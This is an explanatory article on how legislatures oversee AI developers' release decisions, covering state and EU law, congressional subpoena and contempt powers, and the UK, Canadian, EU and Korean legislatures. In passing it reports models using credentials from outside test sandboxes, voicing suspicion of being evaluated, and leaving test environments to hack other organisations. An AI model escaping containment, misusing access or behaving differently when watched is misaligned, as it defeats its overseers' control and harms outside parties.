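# Legislative oversight of AI developers' release and deployment decisions

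## Which release decisions do AI developers make alone, and what is legislative oversight?

Legislative oversight of AI releases is questioning and investigation by a legislature or its committees into how companies make artificial intelligence (AI) models available. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical parameters, often billions of them, which a developer sets by training the program on large amounts of data. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. No statute in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union requires developers to get official approval before offering such a model to the public.

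Since 2023, legislators in Washington, London and several American states have questioned the companies about these decisions, and some companies have later changed course. It is harder to tell whether they did so because of the legislators' questions, because regulators, courts, journalists, large customers and competitors often press the same company in the same weeks.

### The choices in a release

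A developer decides whether, when and to whom to release a model, and with what safeguards, and it can later withdraw the model. Safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, using separate programs (classifiers) to screen what users ask, and setting rules about who may hold an account. Before launch, the developer usually tests the model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards (pre-release testing), and it may invite outsiders to take part. It also decides how bad a test result would have to be for it to hold the model back.

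In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a text-generating model, in stages, on a schedule it set itself. In February it announced the model but published only a small version, citing the risk that people would use the full one to produce deceptive text in bulk. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

The release decision with the longest-lasting consequences is whether to offer a model as a hosted service or release its weights openly. A hosted model stays on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can tighten a filter, close an account or switch the model off for everyone on the same day. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on machines the developer has no connection to. They can also retrain it to remove the refusals and share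 further copies. A developer that regrets the release can delete the file from its own site, but copies already downloaded will keep working. Legislators' questions can therefore affect the release of an open-weight model only if they are asked beforehand.

AI companies also use models internally to write code or run experiments, sometimes well before any customer has access. Outsiders can learn very little about this internal deployment because they have no product to test and no user complaints to draw on. They rely on the company's own publications, employees who speak up, or reports the company is legally required to file.

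### One model, two products

Anthropic's release of 9 November 2026 involved most of these choices. The company launched Claude Fable 5.2 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.2 for approved organisations. The two are "the same underlying model", according to the announcement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). They differ in their safeguards and in who has access.

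When a Fable user makes a request that classifiers flag as high-risk cybersecurity or biology work, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's stated reason, on the product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, is that people could misuse the model's abilities in these fields for far-reaching cyberattacks or to build biological weapons. Security teams and life scientists can apply for fuller access through verification programmes. Anthropic also makes an exception for business customers outside the cybersecurity programme, who can still use Mythos 5.2 through a code-scanning product, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

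Anthropic also decided how strict the filter would be. In early testing it recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with the previous version, and it describes the safeguards as equally robust. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models companies choose to give it, tested the model before release, as did the evaluators METR and Frontier Design. Anthropic ran its own trials in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Help Net Security reported that both new versions voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.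 Anthropic assessed the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low and proceeded with the release.

Such judgements can change quickly. Anthropic at first gave only a handful of organisations access to its Mythos-class technology, which it considered too disruptive for any existing safeguards. Less than three months later it released a public version, Fable 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Better safeguards may well have justified the change, but Anthropic was also the one to decide whether they did.

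### What the law requires before a release

As of December 2026, California has the only American state law of this kind in force. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. By the time they deploy a model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

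No official has to read or approve that report before the launch. If the developer fails to publish, misleads the public about the risk or breaks its own framework, the state's Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company at the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The law does more to hold developers to their commitments, since a developer that writes a release rule into its framework is then legally bound by it. But the developer may change the rule if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

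SB 53 also gives the public little information about internal deployment. The statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company that uses a model only in-house does not have to publish a release report. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Those summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

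New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, would have forbidden a developer to release a model that the developer itself judged to carry an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the original article with duties that closely follow California's, but it requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days California allows. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The state's new AI office receives reports under these provisions, but developers do not need its consent to launch a model.

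Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits, which California and New York do not require (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). An annual audit is poorly suited to stopping a particular launch, because a developer may release several models between audits. Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, with penalties of $1 million and then $3 million (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

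The European Union is the exception among these jurisdictions. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. Under Article 93 of the act, it can also request that a provider withdraw or recall a model. A public body can therefore stop a release in Europe, but only by intervening against a particular model, as there is no general licensing requirement.

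In Britain, AI developers can legally decline pre-release testing by AISI, and AISI cannot block a launch. In November 2025 a minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, told the House of Lords that AISI had tested over 30 models and that its findings had led to "tangible changes" before deployment. Her answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), did not name the models or describe the changes. In 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The government replied that it was still working closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to the Press Association story in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. By November AISI was again one of the testers of an Anthropic model.

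### The federal government's improvised veto

The US federal government has relied on voluntary testing too. In 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing agreements. The centre had no permanent legal standing, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. An executive order of 2 June then invited developers to provide access for up to 30 days before a release. The order created no licence, mandatory test or government veto, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026).

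Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department nevertheless told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company attributed the order to a reported method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and argued that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. It also said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent statutory process.

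The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on a regulation about military-intelligence uses abroad. Treating access to a model as an export was new, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The same day another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, nineteen days after the order, after agreeing to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* criticised the private negotiation of those terms and called on Congress to legislate.

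The line between government requests and requirements remains unclear. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret a month later, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The order contains no licence, so the term is Conner's judgement of how the arrangement works in practice, though events in June gave developers a reason to take it seriously.

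### What counts as legislative oversight

Every intervention in the Fable 5 affair came from the executive branch. Legislative oversight uses other tools. A member or committee can send a company a letter with questions and a deadline for reply. A committee can also hold a hearing, where company executives answer questions in public, or open an investigation and gather documents and interviews over months. It may then publish a report with findings and recommendations. Even a committee that can compel a company to provide information cannot order it to delay a model or change a filter.

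Other public bodies can issue orders or impose penalties. A regulator such as the European Commission applies existing rules. An attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, sues those who break them, and a court decides the case and can issue orders. A minister, or in the United States a cabinet secretary, uses powers that a legislature delegated earlier, as the Commerce Secretary did in June. Companies have practical reasons to distinguish between these bodies and to give them consistent answers. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients after the November elections, predicted more congressional oversight in the next year. It urged companies to check that any voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law enforces directly, matches what they are telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

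Information from one channel can also reach another. California's Attorney General and emergency office may pass safety incident reports to the state legislature. A developer that blacks out parts of a published safety document must keep the full text for five years, and investigators could later ask for it.

A correction, in the sense used here, is a change that a developer makes after exposure without an order from a regulator or court. Corrections come in four grades, according to how far they reach into the release decision:

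1. A statement: the company explains, apologises or promises something, in testimony, a letter or a press release.
2. A written policy change: it alters a document that governs its conduct, such as a safety framework, its terms of use or a testing agreement.
3. A product change: the model or service works differently for users, for instance through a new filter, an age check or the removal of a feature.
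4. A release delayed, restricted or withdrawn.

A higher grade does not always mean a better or more lasting result. A two-week delay may matter less than a permanent rule on testing, particularly in a state that penalizes breaking the rule. Product changes can loosen safeguards as well as tighten them. The grade also does not show who deserves the credit. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026 under a government order, so the withdrawal was not a correction, although it looks like the fourth grade. The restricted access to Mythos 5.2 in November was not a correction either, because Anthropic launched the model with that restriction.

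## What can the US Congress compel from an AI company, and who controls that power?

Congress can force an AI company to hand over documents and its executives to testify under oath. In practice, the majority party in each chamber controls that power because it supplies the committee chairs and has the votes. Committees seldom need to use it. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) describes informal contacts and voluntary cooperation as the predominant part of congressional investigations. But a company has more reason to cooperate when it knows that the committee could compel it.

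### The legal basis for questioning private companies

The US Constitution does not mention a power to investigate. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court inferred one from Congress's power to make laws. A Senate committee was looking into why the Attorney General, Harry Daugherty, had failed to prosecute people involved in the Teapot Dome corruption scandal. It subpoenaed his brother Mally, the president of an Ohio bank, according to Constitutional Law Reporter's *Investigatory Power of Congress Under McGrain v. Daugherty* (2019). A lower court sided with Mally because it thought the senators really wanted to put the Attorney General on trial. The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that each chamber may compel a private individual to give testimony that it needs in order to legislate. It also presumed that the Senate had such a purpose, since Congress could pass laws on the subject.

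Congress can regulate products sold across state lines, so it can investigate how companies test and release AI models, and developers would find it hard to argue otherwise. A committee does not need a pending bill, and its inquiry can be valid even if it produces no legislation. Judges generally decline to examine the members' motives, but they are stricter about procedure. A committee must stay within the subjects its chamber has assigned to it and follow its own rules, and the Supreme Court has overturned contempt convictions where committees failed to do so.

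The main limits on Congress's investigative power come from *Watkins v. United States* (1957). John Watkins, a trade union official, refused to tell a House committee which of his former associates had been Communists. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned his conviction for contempt of Congress because the committee had not made clear how its questions related to the subject under inquiry. A witness who risks jail for staying silent must be able to judge whether a question is pertinent. The Court also said Congress has no power "to expose for the sake of exposure", and condemned investigations meant only to punish the people investigated.

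A committee may ask what a developer knew about a model's dangers before launch in order to decide whether to require testing by law, but it may not put the executives who approved the launch on trial. This distinction is less clear in practice, because the same question can serve either purpose and courts rarely ask which one the members intended.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Mazars USA, LLP* (2020) changed little for companies. House committees had subpoenaed President Trump's financial records from his accountants and banks. The Court told the lower courts to consider whether Congress could get the information elsewhere, whether the subpoena was broader than necessary, how well the committee had documented its legislative purpose, and how much the subpoena would burden the President. It required this stricter test because Congress and the President are rival branches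 of government. An AI developer is not a branch of government, so it cannot insist that a committee try every other source first. The test could matter to a developer if a committee sought the President's personal papers from the developer's files.

### From a letter to a subpoena

Suppose a House committee is considering a law on pre-release testing. A developer has released a model and published a summary of its safety tests, as California requires of the largest companies. The committee writes to ask for the full results, including those from tests of whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

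The letter has no legal force, so the developer can comply, ignore it or offer something less. *Protecting Information in Congressional Investigations*, a guide from the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists the usual compromises, including a narrower set of documents, written answers, a different witness or a private review of sensitive material. Here the developer might let committee staff read the results in its offices without taking copies. The Reagan administration once settled a dispute with a House committee similarly, by making documents available for one day with no photocopying.

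The committee might also invite the head of the developer's testing team to a voluntary, transcribed interview. Companies often accept such invitations. Three Republican-led House committees scheduled an interview of this kind with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of chipmaker Nvidia, for 1 December 2026 and planned to question the company's general counsel the next day, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026).

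Interviews are voluntary, but anyone who knowingly makes a false statement in a committee's investigation, even if not under oath, faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. A witness who lies under oath can also be prosecuted for perjury. Another statute makes it a crime to corruptly obstruct an inquiry, for instance by destroying or altering documents. A developer therefore runs less legal risk by declining to answer a letter than by answering it misleadingly, so its lawyers will probably prefer silence or a carefully limited reply.

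If the developer still refuses, the committee can issue a subpoena. In the great majority of House committees the chair can do this alone, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member, who is the other party's senior member on the committee. The subpoena can demand the test results, require the chief executive to appear at a hearing, or both. In the 2025–26 Congress, the House also allowed almost all its standing committees to take depositions, in which staff lawyers question a witness under oath and in private. A deposition may work better for a technical subject than a hearing, where each member has only a few minutes to ask questions and the witness may not know the details.

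The developer generally cannot sue to block the subpoena, because the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work. A company that objects has to refuse, wait for the committee to act and then raise its objections in court. If the committee instead subpoenas someone else who holds the results, such as an outside evaluator, the developer could sue the evaluator to stop it from complying, as Trump sued his accountants. An evaluator that wants to help but has signed a confidentiality agreement might welcome the subpoena because it provides legal cover. Congressional staff call this a "friendly subpoena".

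### What the company can withhold

Federal law gives the developer no general right to withhold the results from Congress as trade secrets, though that is its most likely objection. The Trade Secrets Act punishes federal officials who disclose confidential business information without authority, but the Congressional Research Service found nothing in the act's history to suggest that Congress meant to bind itself. Federal courts have also held that a law against public disclosure does not excuse a private party from giving documents to Congress, because disclosure to a committee is not disclosure to the public.

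The developer may still have a good practical argument against disclosure, because competitors could learn from detailed test results how the model works, and criminals could learn which safeguards fail. A committee can respond by accepting redactions or taking the material in closed session. A House committee can normally release what it receives in closed session only by majority vote. That gives the company some protection, but it depends on the restraint of the same members who demanded the documents.

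Whether a witness can withhold information from Congress by claiming legal privilege is less settled. Committees must respect privileges that come from the Constitution, but Congress has long held that it is not bound by common-law privileges, which judges developed. These include the attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and the people they advise. In practice, a committee weighs its need for the information against the harm to the witness, and gives a sound claim considerable weight. In *Mazars*, however, the U.S. Supreme Court remarked that people who receive congressional subpoenas "have long been understood to retain common law and constitutional privileges". The remark was not part of the Court's ruling and does not bind other courts. Point of Order's *Mazars and Common Law Privileges Before Congress* (2020), a blog post on congressional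 law, disputed that any such understanding existed for common-law privileges.

A developer could use this uncertainty by having its lawyers commission the safety tests and then claiming privilege over everything that followed. The claim would be strongest for the lawyers' advice about whether to launch and much weaker for the test measurements. Neither side would have many court decisions to rely on because, as Crowell & Moring note, it seldom makes sense to litigate a dispute with a committee.

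The Constitution would give the developer little more protection. Its executives may refuse to give testimony that could incriminate them, but a corporation has no such right. Incriminating contents do not protect a document either. The developer could object that the subpoena is unreasonably broad, but in 1960 the Supreme Court upheld one for all of an organisation's records, correspondence and memoranda on the relevant subjects. The Court has never struck down a congressional subpoena on First Amendment grounds.

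### If the company defies the subpoena

The committee can then vote to report the developer, or the executive who received the subpoena, for contempt. The full House votes next, by established practice, and if it approves, the Speaker certifies the case to a federal prosecutor. The U.S. Code's *Refusal of witness to testify or produce papers* (2024) makes the offence a misdemeanour, punishable by one to twelve months in jail and a fine of $100 to $1,000. Later sentencing law raised the maximum fine for an individual to $100,000. That is still trivial for a frontier developer, so the threat of jailing a named executive matters more.

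Criminal contempt has two weaknesses: a conviction punishes the witness but does not necessarily produce the documents, and the Justice Department, which answers to the President, controls the prosecution. The statute describes bringing the case before a grand jury as the prosecutor's "duty", but successive administrations have claimed discretion to decline. Most of those disputes concerned government officials acting on a president's instructions. A private company lacks that protection, but an administration that favoured the company could still decline to prosecute.

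A civil lawsuit is better suited to getting the test results. A judge can order the developer to produce them, and a developer that still refuses is defying a court as well as Congress. A federal statute expressly allows the Senate to bring such suits against private parties, as it did in 2016 when investigating the advertising site Backpage. The House has no equivalent statute. It has won such cases before, but in its suit against Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, an appeals court panel ruled that it had no right to sue without one. The full appeals court set that ruling aside when the parties settled, which left the question open. McGahn gave the committee an interview in June 2021, more than two years after it had subpoenaed him.

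Each chamber also has an inherent contempt power, which lets it order its Sergeant at Arms to arrest a witness and hold them until they comply or the current Congress ends. It doesn't need a prosecutor or a court to do this. Neither chamber appears to have used the power since the 1930s, and critics have called it cumbersome and unseemly. The House seems unlikely to detain a chief executive over test results.

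The dispute would therefore most likely end in a negotiated disclosure. Delay would also favor the developer, because a committee that first asks about a model at launch could spend months or years enforcing its demand, and the developer could replace the model several times in that period. The information might still help Congress write a testing law, but it would come too late to affect the model's release.

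### What the minority party can do

In this example, the committee's chair wanted the documents. A minority member who wanted them could have sent the first letter but done little more, because minority members of the House cannot convene an official hearing or issue a subpoena.

Democrats ran into this limit in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had left test environments and hacked other organisations. On 10 August, nineteen House Democrats wrote to the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). They asked him to work with the relevant committees to schedule open hearings immediately, with the chief executives of the largest AI companies testifying under oath. They wanted to know what had caused the incidents, whether the companies had been negligent and what regulation would prevent more of them.

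Johnson had no obligation to act on the letter. The Speaker had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, called the meeting very good and productive, and described a light-touch approach to regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). Democrats also wrote directly to the two companies, in letters with 51 signatories (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). They set OpenAI a deadline but could not enforce it. A misleading reply probably would not have been a crime, because the false-statements law covers investigations under the authority of a committee or other body of Congress, and these members wrote on their own account.

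The minority party can sometimes force a vote, but it needs support from the other party to win it. In June 2025 Democrats on the House Oversight Committee moved to subpoena Elon Musk, who headed the AI developer xAI and had led the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme. The Republican majority blocked the motion.

Members can also hold events that resemble hearings. In September 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, hosted one on AI policy as co-chair of the Monopoly Busters Caucus, an informal group of members with no committee powers. News India Times listed the witnesses as a former Meta employee turned whistleblower, a mother whose son had died after following guidance from ChatGPT, a co-director of the AI Now Institute and a co-founder of a climate group of Amazon employees. Such witnesses can describe harms and criticise companies in public, but none of them could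 be expected to produce a frontier developer's internal test results, and Jayapal could not summon anyone who could. At the event she also announced a forthcoming bill that would require AI companies to hold a federal charter, as banks do.

The minority party has more leverage in the Senate than in the House. Only the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee let the chair issue a subpoena without the ranking member's consent. In other Senate committees, a chair without that consent generally needs a committee vote, which the majority can win if it stays united. Individual senators can also delay other business to win concessions. A statute lets seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or five of the Senate Homeland Security committee, request information from federal agencies. Members might use it to seek the government's tests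 of a model, but the statute does not cover requests to companies, and courts have not settled whether members can enforce it.

### What changes on 3 January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and will take control when the new Congress convenes on 3 January. Congress's legal powers will stay the same, but the people who asked Johnson for hearings will belong to the party that schedules them. A party committee recommends Democratic chairs for House committees, all House Democrats vote on them, and the full House then confirms the list. No chair is official until 3 January, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026). Robert Garcia is expected to chair House Oversight, Jamie Raskin House Judiciary, and Maria Cantwell Senate Commerce. Maggie Hassan is expected to chair the Senate Homeland Security committee, where she could issue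 subpoenas without Republican consent if the present rules continue.

Their public plans for AI developers are still vague. Zoe Lofgren, who is seeking the chair of the House science committee, has promised to focus on "responsible regulations for AI", according to the National Law Review's *Business Planning Regarding the Coming Congressional Investigations in 2027*. Garcia's election-night advice to "lawyer up" was for President Trump and the Republicans, and Garcia has named corruption in the administration as the first priority. The most definite promise about a technology company came from Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, who said on 23 November that Congress would conduct a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. That dispute is about chip export controls and has little to do with model releases.

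Law firms predict more oversight than the committee chairs have promised. The National Law Review article predicts requests for documents and executive testimony on safety incidents, model testing and developers' legal liability. No committee has announced such an agenda, and the forecast comes from a lawyer writing for business clients, who may pay for help preparing.

The incoming chairs have already taken some steps. Hassan advertised for investigators and for a policy adviser on AI security and safety. Raskin's staff advertised for investigative lawyers within a day of the election, and Raskin has sent technology companies a series of letters about data centres, according to another National Law Review article. Some committee leaders have asked the leading AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress. A minority can do all of these things. Hassan's advertisement is the best evidence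 of serious interest in AI developers, because a committee without technical staff would struggle to know which test results to ask for.

If a developer defies a House subpoena in 2027, a Democratic House can vote to hold it in contempt, but President Trump's appointees at the Justice Department will decide whether to prosecute. A Senate committee will be better placed, since the Senate can vote to sue the company without going through the Justice Department. Companies may still face more demands if the administration refuses to provide documents and witnesses. Another article in the National Law Review suggests that investigators may then turn to companies and private citizens, who run a greater risk by refusing.

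## How do the powers of other legislatures compare?

Several legislatures claim powers over witnesses as broad as those of the US Congress, but most have trouble enforcing them, and they usually cannot compel an executive who stays abroad to testify. This seriously limits other countries' legislatures when they want to question AI developers, because most Western companies that build frontier models have their headquarters in the United States. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, is an exception.

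| Legislature | Who may summon | Executives abroad | If a witness refuses | Oath | Who must reply to a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK House of Commons | Select committees, then the whole House | Only once they enter the UK | A formal admonishment | Possible but rare | The government, by convention within two months |
| Canadian House of Commons | Committees, then the whole House | Only once they enter Canada | Admonishment and questioning before the House; prison in theory | Possible | The government, within 120 days if the committee asks |
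| European Parliament | Nobody; committees invite | By invitation only | Loss of access badges | No | The European Commission, if Parliament formally requests a law |
| South Korean National Assembly | Committees and the full Assembly | Hard to enforce | Up to three years in prison, or a fine | Yes | The government, on faults it is told to correct |
| New York City Council | The council and its committees | Generally only people and companies present in New York | A court order, then contempt of court | Yes | Nobody |

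No company has to reply to a report in any of these places.

### What a British summons is worth

Select committees, the cross-party committees of MPs that examine government departments, may "send for persons, papers and records". Hannah White of the Institute for Government, a think tank, explains that they can compel almost anyone in the UK except the Crown and members of either House. If witnesses ignore a summons, the committee can ask the whole House to order them to attend. Anyone who defies the House is in contempt of Parliament.

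The Commons last fined someone for contempt in the 1660s and last imprisoned someone for it in 1880. Its senior officials, the clerks, maintain that both powers survive in theory, though one of them doubted that the police would act on a warrant today. *Written evidence of Professor Tom Hickman QC and Harry Balfour-Lynn (SCC0031)* argues that the powers no longer exist in law, since Parliament can hardly call them essential after not using them for so long.

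Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign in the 2016 referendum on EU membership, showed how little power the House of Commons had left to compel witnesses. In 2018 he refused to give evidence to a committee investigating disinformation, then ignored the first order of its kind from the House in nearly a century. The House admonished him in April 2019. *Will they come when you do call for them?* (Evans, 2021) recounts that he became the Prime Minister's chief political adviser less than four months later. John Benger, then Clerk of the House, wanted committees to be franker about what a summons means. If a witness stays away, he said, "we will publish a criticism of you" (Committee of Privileges, *Oral evidence*, 2019). He also estimated that about 3,000 witnesses appear in each parliamentary session. Committees had issued only 11 or 12 summonses since 2007.

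In June 2022 the Privileges Committee, which deals with contempts, proposed a new criminal offence of ignoring a summons without reasonable excuse, with a maximum sentence of six months in prison. It would have covered people who stayed away or withheld papers, but not those who attended but gave poor answers, according to *Privileges Committee publish further report on select committee powers following consultation* (2022). The main objection was constitutional, because judges would have to decide whether an excuse was reasonable and so might end up reviewing Parliament's own decisions. Critics also doubted that MPs would treat compelled witnesses fairly, given that a witness cannot appeal against a committee's report or sue its members for defamation.

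Evans, a former Commons clerk, replied that Australia, New Zealand, Ireland and the UK's devolved legislatures all have such powers and have not abused them. He took the shortage of cases there as a sign that the threat works, though it may also mean that witnesses rarely refuse. The House of Commons' *Committee of Privileges* (2022) records that Sir Bernard Jenkin, who presented the proposal to MPs, suspected that the government would struggle to find time for it. According to Jones and Ludlam's *Corporate witnesses and the risks of refusal*, neither the Conservative government of the time nor the Labour one that followed took it up.

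British witnesses also risk less than American ones by misleading a committee. Lying to a committee of Congress is a crime even without an oath. In Britain, a lie told under oath would be perjury, but committees seldom use the oath and prosecutors have never brought such a case. In 2016 the Commons found that two News International witnesses had deliberately misled a committee about phone hacking at the company's newspapers, and admonished them more than six years after the inquiry.

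### Zuckerberg stays away and a visitor hands over the files

In 2018 the Commons' Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee wanted to question Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. He sent the company's chief technical officer, who gave evidence in April. In May the committee threatened Zuckerberg with a formal summons but conceded that he would come under its jurisdiction only when he entered the country, according to DW's *UK Parliament threatens Zuckerberg with summons* (2018). He still did not come. In November the committee invited legislators from eight other countries to join it in London for a seven-hour hearing. Zuckerberg did not attend that either, and Richard Allan, a Facebook policy executive, answered the questions.

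The same month, the committee found another way to get Facebook's internal documents. Ted Kramer, the founder of the American app developer Six4Three, was in London on business. Six4Three was suing Facebook in California and held Facebook documents that the court there had sealed. The committee ordered Kramer to hand them over. The serjeant-at-arms, the officer who serves such orders, went to Kramer's hotel and set a two-hour deadline, according to Silicon UK. Kramer missed the deadline but then complied rather than risk being found in contempt.

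The committee published 250 pages on 5 December, including emails about companies that had kept access to data on users' friends after Facebook cut off other developers. Zuckerberg, who had refused three times to appear, responded in a Facebook post within four hours (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Disinformation and 'fake news'*, 2019).

A committee could try the approach that worked with Kramer on an AI safety evaluator who passed through London carrying a developer's test results, but it would need some luck. A visitor with good legal advice might now refuse, because the Cummings case ended in only an admonishment five months after Kramer complied.

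In its final report, the committee made recommendations to the British government and asked for a reply within two months. It complained that ministers had not properly answered several points in its interim report. Ministers can also reply but decline a committee's recommendations. In November 2026 the government replied to a parliamentary report on AI and human rights without committing to an AI bill or to putting AISI on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

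### Canada's open-ended summons

A Canadian committee can summon a witness who declines an invitation, but it cannot punish anyone itself. It reports a refusal to the House of Commons, which decides whether the witness is in contempt and what to do about it. A committee clerk told members in a meeting transcribed by openparliament.ca (2023) that a person abroad could ignore a summons completely.

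In May 2019, the Canadian House of Commons ethics committee voted unanimously to summon Mark Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, to Ottawa (Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Committee Summons Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg to Appear*, 2019). Neither came, though other Facebook representatives did. The committee then approved a summons that would apply if either of them entered Canada. According to Engadget (2019), the committee's chair, Bob Zimmer, admitted that nobody would arrive with handcuffs, but told CNN that contempt of a whole country "would not serve any platform well".

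A witness inside Canada faces more risk. Kristian Firth was a partner in GC Strategies, a contractor on ArriveCAN, the government's pandemic travel app. The House of Commons found him in contempt for refusing to answer some of a committee's questions and evading others. On 17 April 2024 he had to stand at the bar, the barrier at the entrance to the chamber, where the Speaker admonished him and then each party questioned him in turn. The House had last summoned someone to the bar to answer questions in 1913, according to openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #301 of the 44th Parliament, 1st Session*.

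The session fell short of a careful investigation. Firth's doctor had advised against questioning him for health reasons, and the governing Liberals and opposition Conservatives spent part of the session arguing over whether to postpone it. But the House had ordered Firth to answer the questions he had avoided in committee, which the British Commons never managed to do with Cummings.

### The European Parliament can only invite

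The European Parliament makes EU law jointly with the member states' governments, but it cannot compel private witnesses, such as company executives, to attend ordinary hearings or testify before a committee of inquiry. A quarter of its members can request a temporary committee of inquiry under Article 226 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. These committees investigate alleged breaches or bad administration of EU law, so they are better suited to examining whether the Commission enforced the AI Act than why a developer launched a model. Parliament proposed stronger powers for these committees in 2012 but did not get the consent the treaty requires from the Commission and the Council, which represents the governments.

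The European Parliament can bar lobbyists from its buildings. In February 2024 it withdrew the access badges of Amazon's lobbyists after the company declined to attend hearings on working conditions in its warehouses and a planned visit by members fell through. It did the same to the agrochemical company Monsanto in 2017, over a hearing on the weedkiller glyphosate. The penalty is an inconvenience, since lobbyists can meet members elsewhere, but it falls on the people whose job is to influence legislation.

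Parliament's resolutions do not bind companies. If it formally asks the Commission to propose a law, the Commission must give reasons for refusing.

### Criminal penalties in Seoul and court orders in New York

In South Korea, anyone who ignores a National Assembly summons without good reason faces up to three years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 30 million won (roughly $7,000 to $22,000) under the Act on Testimony and Appraisal. Witnesses testify under oath, and perjury carries one to ten years in prison. The committee files a complaint, and prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. Committees often call business leaders, especially during the Assembly's annual audit of the government.

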